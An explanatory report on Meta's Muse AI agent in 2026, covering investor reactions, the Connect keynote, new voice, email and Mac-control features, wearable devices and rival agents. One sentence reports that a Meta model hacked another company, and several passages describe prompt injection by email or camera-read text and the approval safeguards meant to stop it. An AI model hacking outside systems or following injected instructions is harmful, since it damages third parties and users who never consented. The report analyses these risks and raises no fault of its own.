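Investors liked Muse at first. Meta's shares rose 6% on the launch, while shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell 2% (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers*). Meta gained another 11% on Monday, September 21, as Muse climbed the App Store rankings.

The next day, investors turned to the companies that might lose business. American financial shares fell by almost 2% to their lowest close since July, although the S&P 500 barely moved. Telecoms performed worst among European industries. On Wednesday, the day of the Connect keynote, selling was heaviest in online travel, according to *Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them* (Moadel, 2026), which was published while the market was still open.

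| Company | Business | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday, September 22** | | |
| Planet Fitness | Gyms | 9.5% |
| Charles Schwab | Brokerage | More than 6% |
| Allstate | Insurance | 5.5% |
| Orange, BT | Telecoms | About 4% each |
| JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo | Banking | More than 3% each |
| Booking Holdings | Online travel | 2.6% |
| **Wednesday, September 23 (during trading)** | | |
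| Expedia | Online travel | 7% |
| Airbnb | Home rentals | 6% |
| Booking Holdings | Online travel | 5% |

Gyms and banks benefit when customers do not get around to leaving, which Goldman Sachs calls "consumer inertia." Its traders had put together a group of companies that depend on this inertia, including Netflix, Expedia and Booking. The group lost more than 7% over six trading days, according to StockStory's *Etsy, CarGurus, Cars.com, and EverQuote Shares Are Falling* (2026). People keep an expensive phone contract, for example, because comparing the alternatives is tedious. If an agent can compare them and fill out the forms, companies benefit less from inertia. Goldman thought telecoms, insurance and utilities deserved particular attention.

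The argument is reasonable, but Muse cannot have cost these companies much by September 22, because it was two weeks old and available in only one country. The investors were reacting to what agents might do later. Rhys Williams, a strategist at Wayve Capital Management, called Muse undoubtedly negative for such companies, but he thought agents were still mostly a novelty and might become common in two years.

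Even then, people may be slow to switch. Price-comparison websites have made cheaper insurance easy to find for years, and plenty of people still keep their existing policies. Muse could go further by suggesting a change without being asked, but the user would still have to connect the right accounts and approve the new contract. Some companies can also block agents, as Amazon did, though this would be riskier for a smaller company that depends on being found. Shares in EverQuote, which helps people compare insurance, fell along with those of the insurers, apparently because investors feared that agents would replace comparison services too.

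Mostly Borrowed Ideas, an analyst with a large holding in Airbnb, tried Muse about ten days after its launch and asked for five places to stay within two hours of home. Muse looked through the analyst's past Airbnb stays and travel videos saved on Instagram, then suggested several. When the analyst picked a farmhouse, Muse took a minute to find that booking it directly would cost 60% less. The analyst then sold all their Airbnb shares and bought more Meta shares.

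That discount is too large to be typical. Airbnb's fees are far less than 60% of a booking, so most of the gap must have had another cause, such as the owner setting a lower price elsewhere. The analyst also now gains if other investors come to believe in Muse.

Drew, who hosts the podcast where the analyst told this story, objected that travelers use Airbnb because they do not trust strangers on the internet to give refunds. Many Airbnb hosts also have no website of their own. The analyst replied that agents could judge hosts from reviews across the web and help them list their homes in several places. Reviews may help someone choose a farmhouse, but they do not provide a refund if the listing is fake.

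Ehsan (2026), in *Airbnb Slides to $150*, likewise argued that whether Airbnb belongs in the selloff depends on who owns the supply. A hotel room is usually for sale on the hotel's own website, so an agent can easily book there instead of through Expedia. If a home is listed only on Airbnb, the agent has to book it there.

Booking may have less to lose than Airbnb because it already pays for about a third of its traffic, mostly to Google, so paying an agent's owner instead might change little. Up to 90% of Airbnb's traffic comes directly and is free. Drew added that loyalty-program members account for more than half of the nights booked through Booking, and their points and upgrades give an agent a reason to keep booking there. Neither speaker expected agents to improve the travel companies' prospects, but both thought Uber and DoorDash would be affected later.

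## The Connect keynote: how Meta presented Muse and what it added

Zuckerberg opened the Connect keynote on September 23 by acknowledging that people in the industry disagreed widely about the future. He said Meta's staff were "optimists because we believe in people." He called Muse the "centerpiece" of that outlook, according to *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026).

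Muse was fifteen days old, but Zuckerberg began and ended the keynote with it. In *The M-pire Strikes Back*, Siegler (2026) could hardly recall a mention of Facebook and counted perhaps two of Instagram.

### From the metaverse to Muse

Zuckerberg said that when Meta, which took its name from the metaverse, began building glasses, it expected the metaverse to arrive before superintelligence and so worked on it first (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026*). But AI advanced faster than Meta expected. Zuckerberg now thinks AI "will be much bigger and more important" than the metaverse, Newsroom America reported, and Meta has shifted its focus to building devices for personal superintelligence, which will run Muse. He expects Muse to become a personal superintelligence that billions of people use over the coming years.

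Siegler noted that Zuckerberg had said before that Meta might have gotten the order wrong. This time he also admitted that the company had changed its focus as a result.

The argument is weaker where it moves from AI to devices. AI could matter more than the metaverse without people needing new hardware to use it. Muse's first users came through phones, the web and WhatsApp, which suggests that existing devices are good enough for much of what it does. Siegler liked the keynote but still thought glasses would not push the iPhone into the background any time soon, if ever.

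Zuckerberg argued that glasses and small devices are quicker to use and have cameras. He told the audience that for people who don't wear glasses, the Muse Charm would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and show it their surroundings. A camera would help someone standing in front of a broken boiler find out which part to order, but it would help much less with comparing insurance policies, for which a larger screen is more useful.

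The argument also gives Meta a way to justify its earlier spending on VR. Fried wrote that most analysts consider that spending a waste, while Zuckerberg has long held that AI could make it pay off. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, told Fried that AI would "enable the next big platform" and that VR and augmented reality were starting to converge into glasses sooner. Meta had reason to reach this conclusion whether or not it was true, so a better test will be whether Muse's users buy the devices.

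Meta is also still working on virtual reality. It plans to build Muse into the operating system of its VR products, and it previewed a new headset in the same keynote. Meta's priorities have shifted definitively from the metaverse to agents, as ClawBeat's *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (2026) described, but much of the hardware Meta once promoted for the metaverse is now hardware for Muse.

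### What Meta is spending

Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026 on infrastructure and other capital expenditures. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses, has lost more than $85 billion since 2021. Newsroom America, drawing on a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that one year of capital spending would exceed those losses combined.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but capital spending differs from a loss, which Meta will not get back. The spending buys data centers and equipment that will last for years and that Meta can use for its other products if Muse disappoints, so the $145 billion is not the price of Muse. It is fairer to compare the amount with Meta's revenue. At the rate of the second quarter of 2026, a little over seven months of advertising revenue would cover it.

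Muse is far from earning enough to cover this spending. Covering one year of it through subscriptions alone would require about 600 million people to take the $20 plan for twelve months, and Wang expects the vast majority of users to stay on the free version. Siegler wrote that the investment was so large that nobody could be sure for several years whether it would fully pay off.

### Spreading AI widely or slowing it down

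Zuckerberg also linked Muse to an argument about safety. He said the way to a safe future was to distribute AI widely and create "the right checks and balances," instead of concentrating it "in the hands of just a few." The August essay made the same argument at greater length, with other people's agents acting as the checks.

That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), but Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea of a coordinated slowdown. His position, as Huamani and Ortutay summarized it, was that individual labs can and should ensure their own technology is safe.

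Competition makes that hard to rely on. Suppose a lab finds a fault in a new model that would take three months to fix. If it waits, a rival may release first and take its customers, so it has a reason to release the model now and fix it later. The rival has the same reason not to wait. A rule that binds both labs means neither loses customers to the other by waiting. A lab's mistakes can also harm people outside the lab. When a Meta model hacked another company in the summer, that company had no say in how Meta had tested the model.

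Meta's side has a serious objection to an agreement among the leading labs. It would give those labs a say in how fast everyone else could improve, and they would be tempted to write rules that suited themselves. When Amodei outlined legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules shaped by the companies they are supposed to restrain. A slowdown could also backfire if it held back the careful developers while others ignored it.

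Still, the two proposals conflict less than they appeared to in the keynote, because Meta's is about who can use AI and Amodei's is about how quickly developers build stronger models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause and suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Meta could accept such a wait and keep offering Muse to billions of people.

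Wide distribution is also a poor substitute for testing. Zuckerberg's checks and balances require agents that fail in different ways, so that one can catch another's mistakes. If a billion Muse agents run on the same model, they all share its faults.

Giving everyone a Muse account also doesn't spread much power. The agents run on Meta's servers, and Meta can change their model, prices or rules for everyone at once. Models that people download and run themselves would fit the argument better. Meta released one in August, the smaller Muse Glimmer, but did not release Muse Spark that way.

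Zuckerberg also said in the keynote that the highest purpose of superintelligence was "creation and invention — not automation," but Muse's main selling point is that it automates errands. The two are compatible if people spend the time they save on making things, which is roughly what Zuckerberg hopes. Meta presented no evidence at Connect that Muse's users do this.

### What Meta added to Muse

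Wang said that having an agent had so far been a "sign of someone who is completely AI-pilled," or fully convinced of AI's importance, and that Muse would make agents more accessible. He and other senior staff then demonstrated Muse with the help of a mascot that looks like a plush toy. *AI: Meta’s Muse & Glasses, with some borrowed Apple Shine* (Parekh, 2026) gives the mascot's name as Jolly.

Many of the everyday uses Meta presented at the conference, such as planning travel and booking restaurants, had already been part of the launch. The new features mostly changed how people talk to Muse and where it can act.

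| Ability | What it adds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time voice | Spoken conversation while Muse works on tasks | Previewed September 23; US rollout from November 5 |
| Choice of voices | Hundreds of voices for the agent | US rollout from November 5 |
| Expressive avatar | An animated character that reacts during the conversation | Previewed September 23; US rollout from November 5 |
| Email address | An address that belongs to the agent | Announced September 23 |
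| Mac control | Use of programs on the user's own computer | Announced September 23 |
| Screen viewing | Continuing access to what is on the user's screen | In preparation on September 27 |
| Muse on AI glasses | Hands-free use | "In the coming months," as of September 23 |

#### Voice

Users can start a voice call with Muse by tapping the phone icon in the top-right corner of the conversation. *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reported that Meta was still preparing these calls for web browsers four days after the keynote. Meta announced the release on November 5 in *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026). *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the feature worked in the phone, web and Mac versions of the app, but only in the United States.

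Meta suggested two kinds of use in the release, which WebWire also carried. The first is for people who find it easier to think out loud, for instance when brainstorming, planning a trip or rehearsing for a job interview. The second is for people who have their hands full or are out for a walk. They can say what needs doing, and Muse will start on it in the background while the conversation continues.

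Unlike an ordinary voice assistant, Muse can work in the background while the user keeps talking to it. Someone planning a weekend in Nashville could ask Muse to look for flights, then discuss which part of the city to stay in while it searches. If the flights are too expensive, the user can change the dates immediately. The same exchange by text might be spread over an afternoon.

Voice makes approvals more awkward. For safety, requests to approve a purchase bypass the AI model. If a request appears only on the screen, a user on a walk has to stop and look at the phone. If Muse reads it aloud, the user has to trust the model's version of it. Using only the screen is safer, but it gives up some of the convenience voice is supposed to provide.

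Speech also suits some kinds of information better than others. A user can compare five hotels on a screen in a few seconds, but hearing five sets of prices and cancellation terms is tedious and hard to follow. Typing and reading will probably remain better for comparing hotels.

#### Video chat and avatars

Meta also announced live video chat. According to Illgner's *Meta VR Glasses, Muse und Ray-Ban 3* (2026), a new model makes real-time video interaction possible for the first time. The user speaks to a visible character, which responds while Muse carries out tasks. *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars, email addresses* (gen-ai.news, 2026) compared the effect to a call with a person.

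Muse already had avatars at launch, but the new ones move. The avatar reacts while listening and speaking, with expressions and gestures that match the conversation. Meta calls the technology behind the two features Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar, according to Gangwar. Users can make their agent look and sound different from everyone else's.

When a voice call goes silent, an avatar's face can show whether Muse is listening, working or disconnected. It may also help people who feel foolish talking to an empty screen.

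However, Muse can look attentive and still book the wrong weekend. People judge one another's understanding partly from nods and expressions, and they may do the same with an agent whose expressions are generated to suit the conversation. That would be a problem if it made them check the agent's work less carefully.

Fear (2026), in *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, disliked the cuteness for a different reason, writing that it made her feel infantilized. A plush toy is an odd way to represent something that Meta calls a step toward superintelligence, but it is a sensible choice for a company that wants nervous newcomers to connect their email.

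#### An email address for each agent

Each person's Muse will get its own email address to send and receive messages on the user's behalf. Fried gave no start date.

At launch, users who wanted Muse to handle email had to connect their own mailbox, which may hold years of private messages. Giving Muse a separate address could make that unnecessary for many tasks. A user could forward a single invitation to Muse, or have a hotel write to it directly, without letting it read their other email. Recipients might also benefit, since it is easier to recognize that an agent wrote a message when it comes from the agent's own address than from the user's account.

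An address also gives strangers an easier way to attempt prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions on a website has to wait for Muse to visit, but one who knows an agent's address could send it a message. The risk depends largely on whether Muse accepts mail from anyone or only from people its owner has approved. Sentinel would remain the main safeguard if a malicious message got through.

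#### Control of a Mac

Mac control may be the new ability with the largest consequences for safety. According to gen-ai.news, Muse will be able to navigate and operate Mac programs by itself. Illgner also reported that it would control applications directly.

Muse's own computer is in Meta's cloud, so at launch Muse could use online services but not a spreadsheet saved on someone's desktop or a program with no web version. With Mac control, a user could, for example, ask it to collect receipts from a folder and enter them in accounting software.

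But the original design kept Muse away from the user's files. Once Muse can operate the Mac, that protection no longer covers anything the user lets it open. This brings Muse closer to OpenClaw and its risks.

Sentinel may not help as much here either, because it is hard to tell whether a click in an unfamiliar program will save a file or overwrite it.

Shabanov reported that Meta was also preparing to let Muse watch a user's screen continuously. Users would no longer have to describe what they are looking at, but over a working day a screen also shows messages from friends, medical results and an employer's documents. The permissions Meta offered at launch apply to one service at a time, while a screen can show content from several services.

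#### More services

Besides the new retail partners, Meta named OpenTable, Spotify and Ticketmaster among the companies that help Muse complete tasks. Muse launched with connectors for restaurants, music and events, so these companies mostly expand its options in areas it already covered. For example, a user could ask Muse to look for concert tickets and a dinner reservation near the venue in the same conversation.

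### How commentators judged the presentation

Siegler gave one of the warmest reviews. He had never seen Zuckerberg so comfortable on stage, and thought the keynote might show a company coming back into its own after a decade of searching for its next big product. In his view, the 2025 keynote had relied too heavily on smart glasses. This time, Muse came first and the glasses were one of several ways to reach it. Siegler had often found Zuckerberg's talk of empowering people hollow, but he could see how Muse might empower them.

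Parekh agreed that Muse was the real story and called it the surprise consumer hit of September. He was less impressed by the hardware and regarded most of what Meta showed as "Science Projects" for early adopters. He also counted three times that Zuckerberg borrowed from Apple and Steve Jobs to sell the rest of the lineup.

These judgments are mostly about the presentation and Meta's strategy, rather than how well Muse does its jobs. A keynote can show that a feature works once, under conditions the company has chosen, but not how often it fails, which people need to know before they give Muse access to their email.

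Even the favorable reviewers thought Meta had a trust problem. Siegler wrote that many people dislike the company and even more distrust it, which is especially awkward for a product that needs access to their accounts. He added that its social networks had hurt many people, perhaps millions. Techsponential called this "reputational debt" but saw Muse's top ranking in the App Store as a sign that people were willing to give Meta a chance. Both can be right, since downloading a free app takes far less trust than connecting a bank account to it.

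Siegler also noted that Zuckerberg described charging a small fee on transactions as only the current plan, which left open the possibility of advertising later. Meta already has the advertisers, and its heavy spending on data centers will make the extra income hard to refuse.

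## Muse on smart glasses, VR glasses and the Muse Charm

At Connect, Meta said it would bring Muse to its AI glasses, to a new virtual-reality headset called Meta VR Glasses and to the Muse Charm, a small device made for the agent. Muse runs on Meta's servers, so the device only has to send the request and deliver the answer, which something the size of a keychain can do if it has a good connection.

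### What a wearable adds and what it costs

To ask Muse for something on a phone, the user has to take the phone out, unlock it, open the app and type. With a Charm, the user presses a button and speaks, which saves perhaps ten seconds. That helps with small jobs, such as rescheduling a haircut or adding batteries to a shopping list, because people often forget them before they next open the app. It hardly matters for a flight search that takes Muse an hour.

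People also don't have to describe an object that the camera can see. Someone who likes the chairs in a café can look at one and ask Muse to find the same model for less than $200.

A phone can photograph the chair too, so for a request like this glasses save a few steps but add no new ability. They would add more if Muse noticed things by itself and, for example, reminded the wearer in a supermarket that there was no coffee at home. But the camera would have to be on for much of the day, which would drain the battery and record everyone nearby. Meta has avoided this with the Charm. *Meta Muse Charm* (Park, 2026) reports that the company told CNBC the device's microphone and cameras turn on only when the owner activates them.

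The main disadvantage for an agent is that its actions are harder to check on a small screen. A phone can show a hotel booking's date, room type, price and cancellation terms, but most of Meta's glasses have no screen. Requests are also more likely to need checking, because speech and pictures can be vaguer than typing. Someone who says "Order that one" in front of a shelf knows which product they mean, but the camera may have six in view.

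Approving a purchase on a device without a screen is as awkward as it is during a voice call. A program separate from the AI model could read the exact details aloud, so that the model could not reword them. Otherwise, the user has to take out their phone.

A camera gives attackers another way to try prompt injection, since it lets Muse read posters, menus and stickers as well as web pages and emails. The attack is less practical than a malicious email because the victim has to look at the malicious text, but Muse's defenses still have to cover it.

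If the glasses run out of power, Muse keeps working and the user can answer its questions on a phone, which makes short battery life less of a problem. Having to speak aloud may bother people more, because few would want to discuss a medical appointment on a crowded train.

### AI glasses

Meta's glasses already have an assistant, Meta AI, which mostly answers questions. Muse would let wearers give it whole tasks. Someone who passes a concert poster, for example, could ask for two tickets under $80. The glasses would send the request and a picture of the poster to Meta's servers. Muse would read the band's name and the date, check the wearer's calendar and look for seats, and the glasses would speak the result.

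So far Meta has shown this only as a preview. Techsponential thought directing an agent from glasses could be a compelling use, partly because Meta AI alone is not a strong reason to buy them. OpenAI has far more subscribers for its assistant than Meta does, and Google and Apple can connect theirs to more of a person's other devices and services.

The names may confuse buyers, because glasses can use the Muse Spark model and still lack the Muse agent. Meta promoted Muse Spark in June 2026 when it introduced its own-brand line, Meta Glasses.

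Meta told Fried in September that Muse would reach the glasses "in the coming months" and declined to be more specific. Ten weeks later, it was unclear whether any glasses had it. Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), published on December 3, calls the Charm "the first physical device that helps you talk to your Muse," a hint that people could not yet talk to Muse through their glasses. But the wording is loose, since a phone is a physical device too.

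Fried's report does not name the models that will get Muse. Meta sells all its smart glasses as AI glasses, including the new ones without a camera, so every model may get Muse. Muse's abilities would then depend on the model.

#### Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3)

The third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale on the day of the keynote. It starts at $449, $70 more than the second generation, according to VR.org's *Meta Connect 2026: Everything Announced* (2026). It keeps the 12-megapixel camera and adds an hour of battery life and a new button.

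Ubergizmo's *Muse Charm And Next-Gen Smart Glasses Unveiled* (2026) puts the battery life at nine hours and describes the button as a way to reach Meta AI. The frame is slimmer, and six microphones remove 90% of background noise. Good microphones matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent that mishears "Thursday" as "Tuesday" may book the wrong day rather than just give a useless answer.

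The glasses will also help people hear better, a feature the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Owners pay $149 once for it or subscribe to Meta One, a paid Meta plan.

These glasses have a camera, microphones and speakers, which are all the concert example requires. They have no display, so the wearer would have to approve the tickets using audio or a phone.

#### Ray-Ban Meta Audio

Ray-Ban Meta Audio is Meta's first pair of smart glasses without a camera. It weighs 43 grams and starts at $349. Meta opened preorders on September 23 and said the glasses would ship on October 13. The battery lasts up to 12 hours, or 48 with the charging case.

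Fried wrote that the glasses should appeal to people who want an assistant without the cost and "potential creepiness" of a camera. They save money only compared with other Ray-Ban models. Meta's own-brand glasses have cameras and started at $299 when the company introduced them in June. At Connect, it announced a $249 version of one style, the Adventurer, with a plug-in case.

Techsponential's analyst thought that Meta had started work on the Audio glasses well before the backlash against wearable cameras, because it wanted a lighter and cheaper product. The analyst owns glasses with a camera and mostly uses them to listen to podcasts.

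Many of the jobs people give Muse don't need a camera either, so the Audio glasses may be nearly as useful for reaching an agent as glasses that have one. But a wearer who wants the café's chair will have to describe it.

#### Meta Ray-Ban Display

The Meta Ray-Ban Display looks best suited to checking what an agent is about to do, because it has a screen in the lens. Its $799 price includes the Meta Neural Band, a wristband that detects muscle signals so that the wearer can control the glasses with small hand movements. If Meta brings Muse to this model, the wearer could see the price of the tickets and approve the purchase without speaking or reaching for a phone.

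The wristband also lets wearers write to the assistant by hand, which helps with privacy in public because they don't have to say everything aloud. Meta rolled out this feature in August 2026, Ubergizmo reported.

At Connect, Meta announced software updates for its Display glasses and more places to buy them, but no new hardware. It had planned to start selling the glasses in Canada, France, Italy and the United Kingdom in early 2026 but postponed the launch. On September 23 it opened orders in Canada for CA$1,149 and in the United Kingdom for £749. It also took preorders in France, Italy and Germany at €899, for release on October 13. In the United States, the glasses had been sold out for most of the year since their launch. Meta told Techsponential that supply was catching up, and it planned to sell the glasses online as well as in shops.

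Some people still cannot use the glasses because the lenses support only one prescription per pair, within a fairly narrow range. Techsponential's analyst, who needs progressive lenses, has mostly left a pair in a drawer.

Muse also won't necessarily launch everywhere the glasses do. Buyers in Germany, for example, could own the best glasses for the agent long before they can use Muse.

VR.org found that all five products Meta had announced with a price and a date at earlier conferences since 2023 shipped on time. That record makes the October dates credible, and Meta's American online store listed the Audio glasses by December 1. The record is weaker evidence about Muse on glasses, which has neither a price nor a date. Meta's less definite plans can be delayed, as the Display's late arrival abroad shows.

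Most of the other glasses news was about styling. Meta added editions designed with the singer Lisa and with Kylie Jenner, starting at $399, and expected to offer more than 100 styles by the end of the year. It also began selling Meta Glasses in Singapore, South Korea, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, with Brazil to follow.

### Meta VR Glasses

Meta's new headset looks more like large sunglasses than like the company's earlier Quest headsets. Meta (2026) promised that people could comfortably wear it for hours. Horaczek (2026) explained in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* that it weighs about 100 grams because Meta moved the processor, battery and storage into a separate unit that clips to a pocket. A cable connects the two parts.

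The unit weighs roughly 300 grams, so the wearer carries a total of about 400 grams. Meta describes the glasses as five times lighter than the Quest 3, which would put that headset at about 500 grams. The new design therefore cuts the total weight by only about a fifth, but most of the remaining weight is no longer on the wearer's face.

Meta's VR Glasses have a 5K display for each eye, according to *Meta's new featherweight VR Glasses take a swing at Apple Vision Pro* (Mehta, 2026). Cameras show the wearer the room in color. The glasses can also project a virtual keyboard and trackpad onto a desk and mirror the screen of a Mac or PC. Wearers control them with their eyes and hands, and Meta sells controllers separately. The battery lasts up to three hours when playing high-resolution video.

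The headset costs $1,299.99, well above the price of under $1,000 that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, though Mehta pointed out that it is less than half the price of Apple's Vision Pro. Meta plans to start selling the headset in the United States in spring 2027. At the time of Connect, Meta was not yet taking preorders, but people could sign up for email updates.

Meta plans to build Muse into the headset's operating system, which opens programs and arranges them on the display. This could let Muse do more than it could as a single app. A wearer might ask it to open a spreadsheet next to a web page, or to find a film and invite a friend to watch it, though these examples are guesses. Meta has promoted the headset as a cinema, a courtside seat, a workspace and a gaming console, in that order, but has not included an agent in that list.

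Muse seems most useful in the headset's workspace because the headset, unlike the other devices, is better for checking an agent's work than for making quick requests. Its displays can show five hotels side by side with all their terms, so a wearer could check the work at least as well as on a laptop. But few people will put on a headset and clip a computer to their belt to book a table, so it suits people who are already wearing it for something else.

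### The Muse Charm

On its product page, Meta sells the Charm as a "Pocketable AI Agent and Notetaker" for $299. The owner presses it once and asks for something, without opening an app.

Meta illustrates the page with five pictures of the screen. In one, Muse is listening after a single press, and in another it is taking notes during a meeting. The other three show messages in which Muse warns of a rainy weekend and suggests doing something indoors, offers to book a cheaper flight to Rome, and reminds the owner to leave for Maya's 30th birthday and bring the cake.

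These examples require different amounts of personal information. Muse needs little more than a location to warn about rain, but it can't mention the cake without information about the party, probably from the owner's calendar or messages.

#### Hardware

The Charm is about the size of an Apple Watch and fits on a keychain or in a pocket. Its touchscreen measures roughly 2 inches and mainly shows the Muse mascot, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026) compares the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the 1990s virtual pet. Owners can tap the screen but control the device mostly by voice, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026).

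The Charm has a 5-megapixel camera on the front and a 9-megapixel one on the back, Park wrote. The button on the side contains a fingerprint sensor, and Meta says the fingerprint data stays on the device. The sensor is a sensible precaution for something people clip to their bags, because a thief who could talk to the agent might get into the owner's email through it. The Charm can survive splashes, and its battery lasts up to 24 hours, longer than those in any of Meta's new glasses.

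It also has its own 5G connection, so it needs a phone only for the initial setup. It works with iPhones and Android phones but cannot make calls.

The owner still has to approve any purchase or social media post. A two-inch screen has enough room for a shop's name and a price, but it is much less suitable for a flight with a connection, a baggage fee and a penalty for changes. People who leave their phone at home, as Meta encourages, may have to either approve a summary or wait until they get back.

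Note-taking avoids most of this problem because Muse listens and the owner can read the notes later on a bigger screen. Unlike a voice recorder, an agent could also act on the notes, such as by adding the next meeting to the calendar. Park advised telling the other people in the room before recording, because some US states require everyone's consent.

#### Price and sale

Meta began taking orders for the Charm on December 1, at first only through Muse. Buyers asked the agent for a Charm and approved the order. By December 3, Meta was also selling it in its Meta Lab stores. This roughly matched the schedule Meta gave in September, when it promised to have the device on sale by December. The Charm is available only to adults in the United States.

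The price includes 12 months of Verizon's 5G service from the day the owner activates the device. After that, the owner needs a paid plan to stay connected away from Wi-Fi, and Meta has not announced what it will cost. Verizon may slow the connection once an owner has used a certain amount of data in a month. The Charm has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but Park wrote that Meta had not explained what would still work without a plan.

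The Charm costs $299, as much as Meta Glasses did at launch. The glasses can play music, take pictures hands-free and make calls, though they rely on a phone for their connection. If Muse comes to the glasses soon, people who don't mind wearing glasses will have less reason to buy a Charm.

#### How Meta designed it

The Charm came from Meta's Future Design Studio, a group of fewer than 20 designers. Its leaders, former Apple employees Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, told Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) that the device grew out of a 3D-printed experiment and became a product in less than a year. The studio's first hires arrived in February 2026, so work on the Charm probably began months before the public knew about Muse.

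Sorrentino has been trying to persuade Meta, which is used to releasing products quickly and fixing them later, that more polish is worth the time. His motto is "slow is smooth, and smooth is fast." In September, however, Techsponential wrote that Meta was rushing the Charm to market before OpenAI could release its own device.

The designers also wanted to win over people who are wary of Meta. Cool Hunting's writer has carried a Charm since November 30 to find out whether it can be useful without his data. Without that data, it should be able to research a product or explain a museum exhibit, but it would handle appointments and email poorly.

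#### The first reviews

The most informative early review came from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who used a Charm for a week. According to Park's summary, Gurman had it order food, book a haircut, post an Instagram Story and handle email. These are the kinds of errands Meta advertises, and Gurman's test shows that a person can get them done through a device with a tiny screen.

Gurman was less convinced that the device was necessary. It needed a strong connection, could not make calls and added little to what Muse's smartwatch app already offered. He called it "version zero of something bigger."

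Watches are serious competition for the Charm. A watch stays on the wrist, so it is at least as quick to reach as something in a pocket, and many people already own one. The Charm has cameras, but so does a phone, so its clearest advantage is for people who want to go out without one. Those people can't use the Charm to call anyone.

Earlier attempts at wearable assistants have fared badly. Tsai's post links to a February 2025 post about the end of one, the Ai Pin from the startup Humane. Meta starts from a better position because Muse was popular before the Charm existed. But buyers can also do without the Charm more easily, since they have Muse on their phones.

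One reviewer's week with the Charm is too little to show how often it fails or whether people will keep carrying it once it is no longer new. Gurman is also more familiar with gadgets than the newcomers Meta wants to reach. Some newcomers might find a single button less intimidating than an app, but they would have to set up Muse on a phone first.

### Devices and delivery

| Device | What Muse does on it | Price | Date promised on September 23 | Position in early December |
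|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Planned for AI glasses: spoken requests, with a camera view | From $449 | On sale that day; Muse "in the coming months" | Glasses on sale; arrival of Muse unconfirmed |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Planned for AI glasses: spoken requests only | From $349 | October 13; Muse "in the coming months" | In Meta's US online store; arrival of Muse unconfirmed |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Planned for AI glasses: spoken requests, with a camera view and a screen | $799 in the US | Orders that day in Canada and the UK; October 13 in France, Italy and Germany; Muse "in the coming months" | In Meta's US online store; deliveries abroad and arrival of Muse unconfirmed |
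| Meta Glasses, Adventurer with plug-in case | Planned for AI glasses: spoken requests, with a camera view | $249 | October 23; Muse "in the coming months" | Delivery and arrival of Muse unconfirmed |
| Meta Glasses, Lisa and Kylie Jenner editions | Planned for AI glasses: spoken requests, with a camera view | From $399 | No separate date; Muse "in the coming months" | Lisa editions in Meta's US online store; arrival of Muse unconfirmed |
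| Meta VR Glasses | Planned as part of the operating system | $1,299.99 | Spring 2027 | Not yet due |
| Muse Charm | Spoken requests, camera view, meeting notes and suggestions | $299 | By December | On sale in the US; orders opened December 1 |

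## Rival consumer agents and devices

In an account of Connect titled *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*, Fried (2026) wrote that Meta had "raced ahead" of OpenAI, Apple and others working on small AI devices. Techsponential, also writing about Connect, thought Meta's new glasses had put it ahead of competition that had yet to arrive.

Both wrote mainly about hardware. By early December, OpenAI and Google also had agents that could do much of what Muse does, and Samsung was taking orders for glasses that run Google's assistant.

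### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, six days after the Connect keynote. A Dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts its user connects. Like Muse, it has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that users give a Dot a goal and set limits on what it can do by itself.

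OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example that shows why an agent needs to run for weeks. A Dot finds that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A chatbot could draft the same request, but only if the user already knew about the lower price.

At first, people with personal accounts needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Dots used a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people used them. On December 2, OpenAI added Dots to its $20 Plus plan.

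That change depended on cheaper computing. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that, since November, Dots have sent some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, which ran every Dot at launch. One newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's test of jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

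OpenAI still has no free version of Dots. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise the $20 billion it wants from investors, so giving an agent away is harder for it than for Meta, which earned more than that from advertising in a single quarter.

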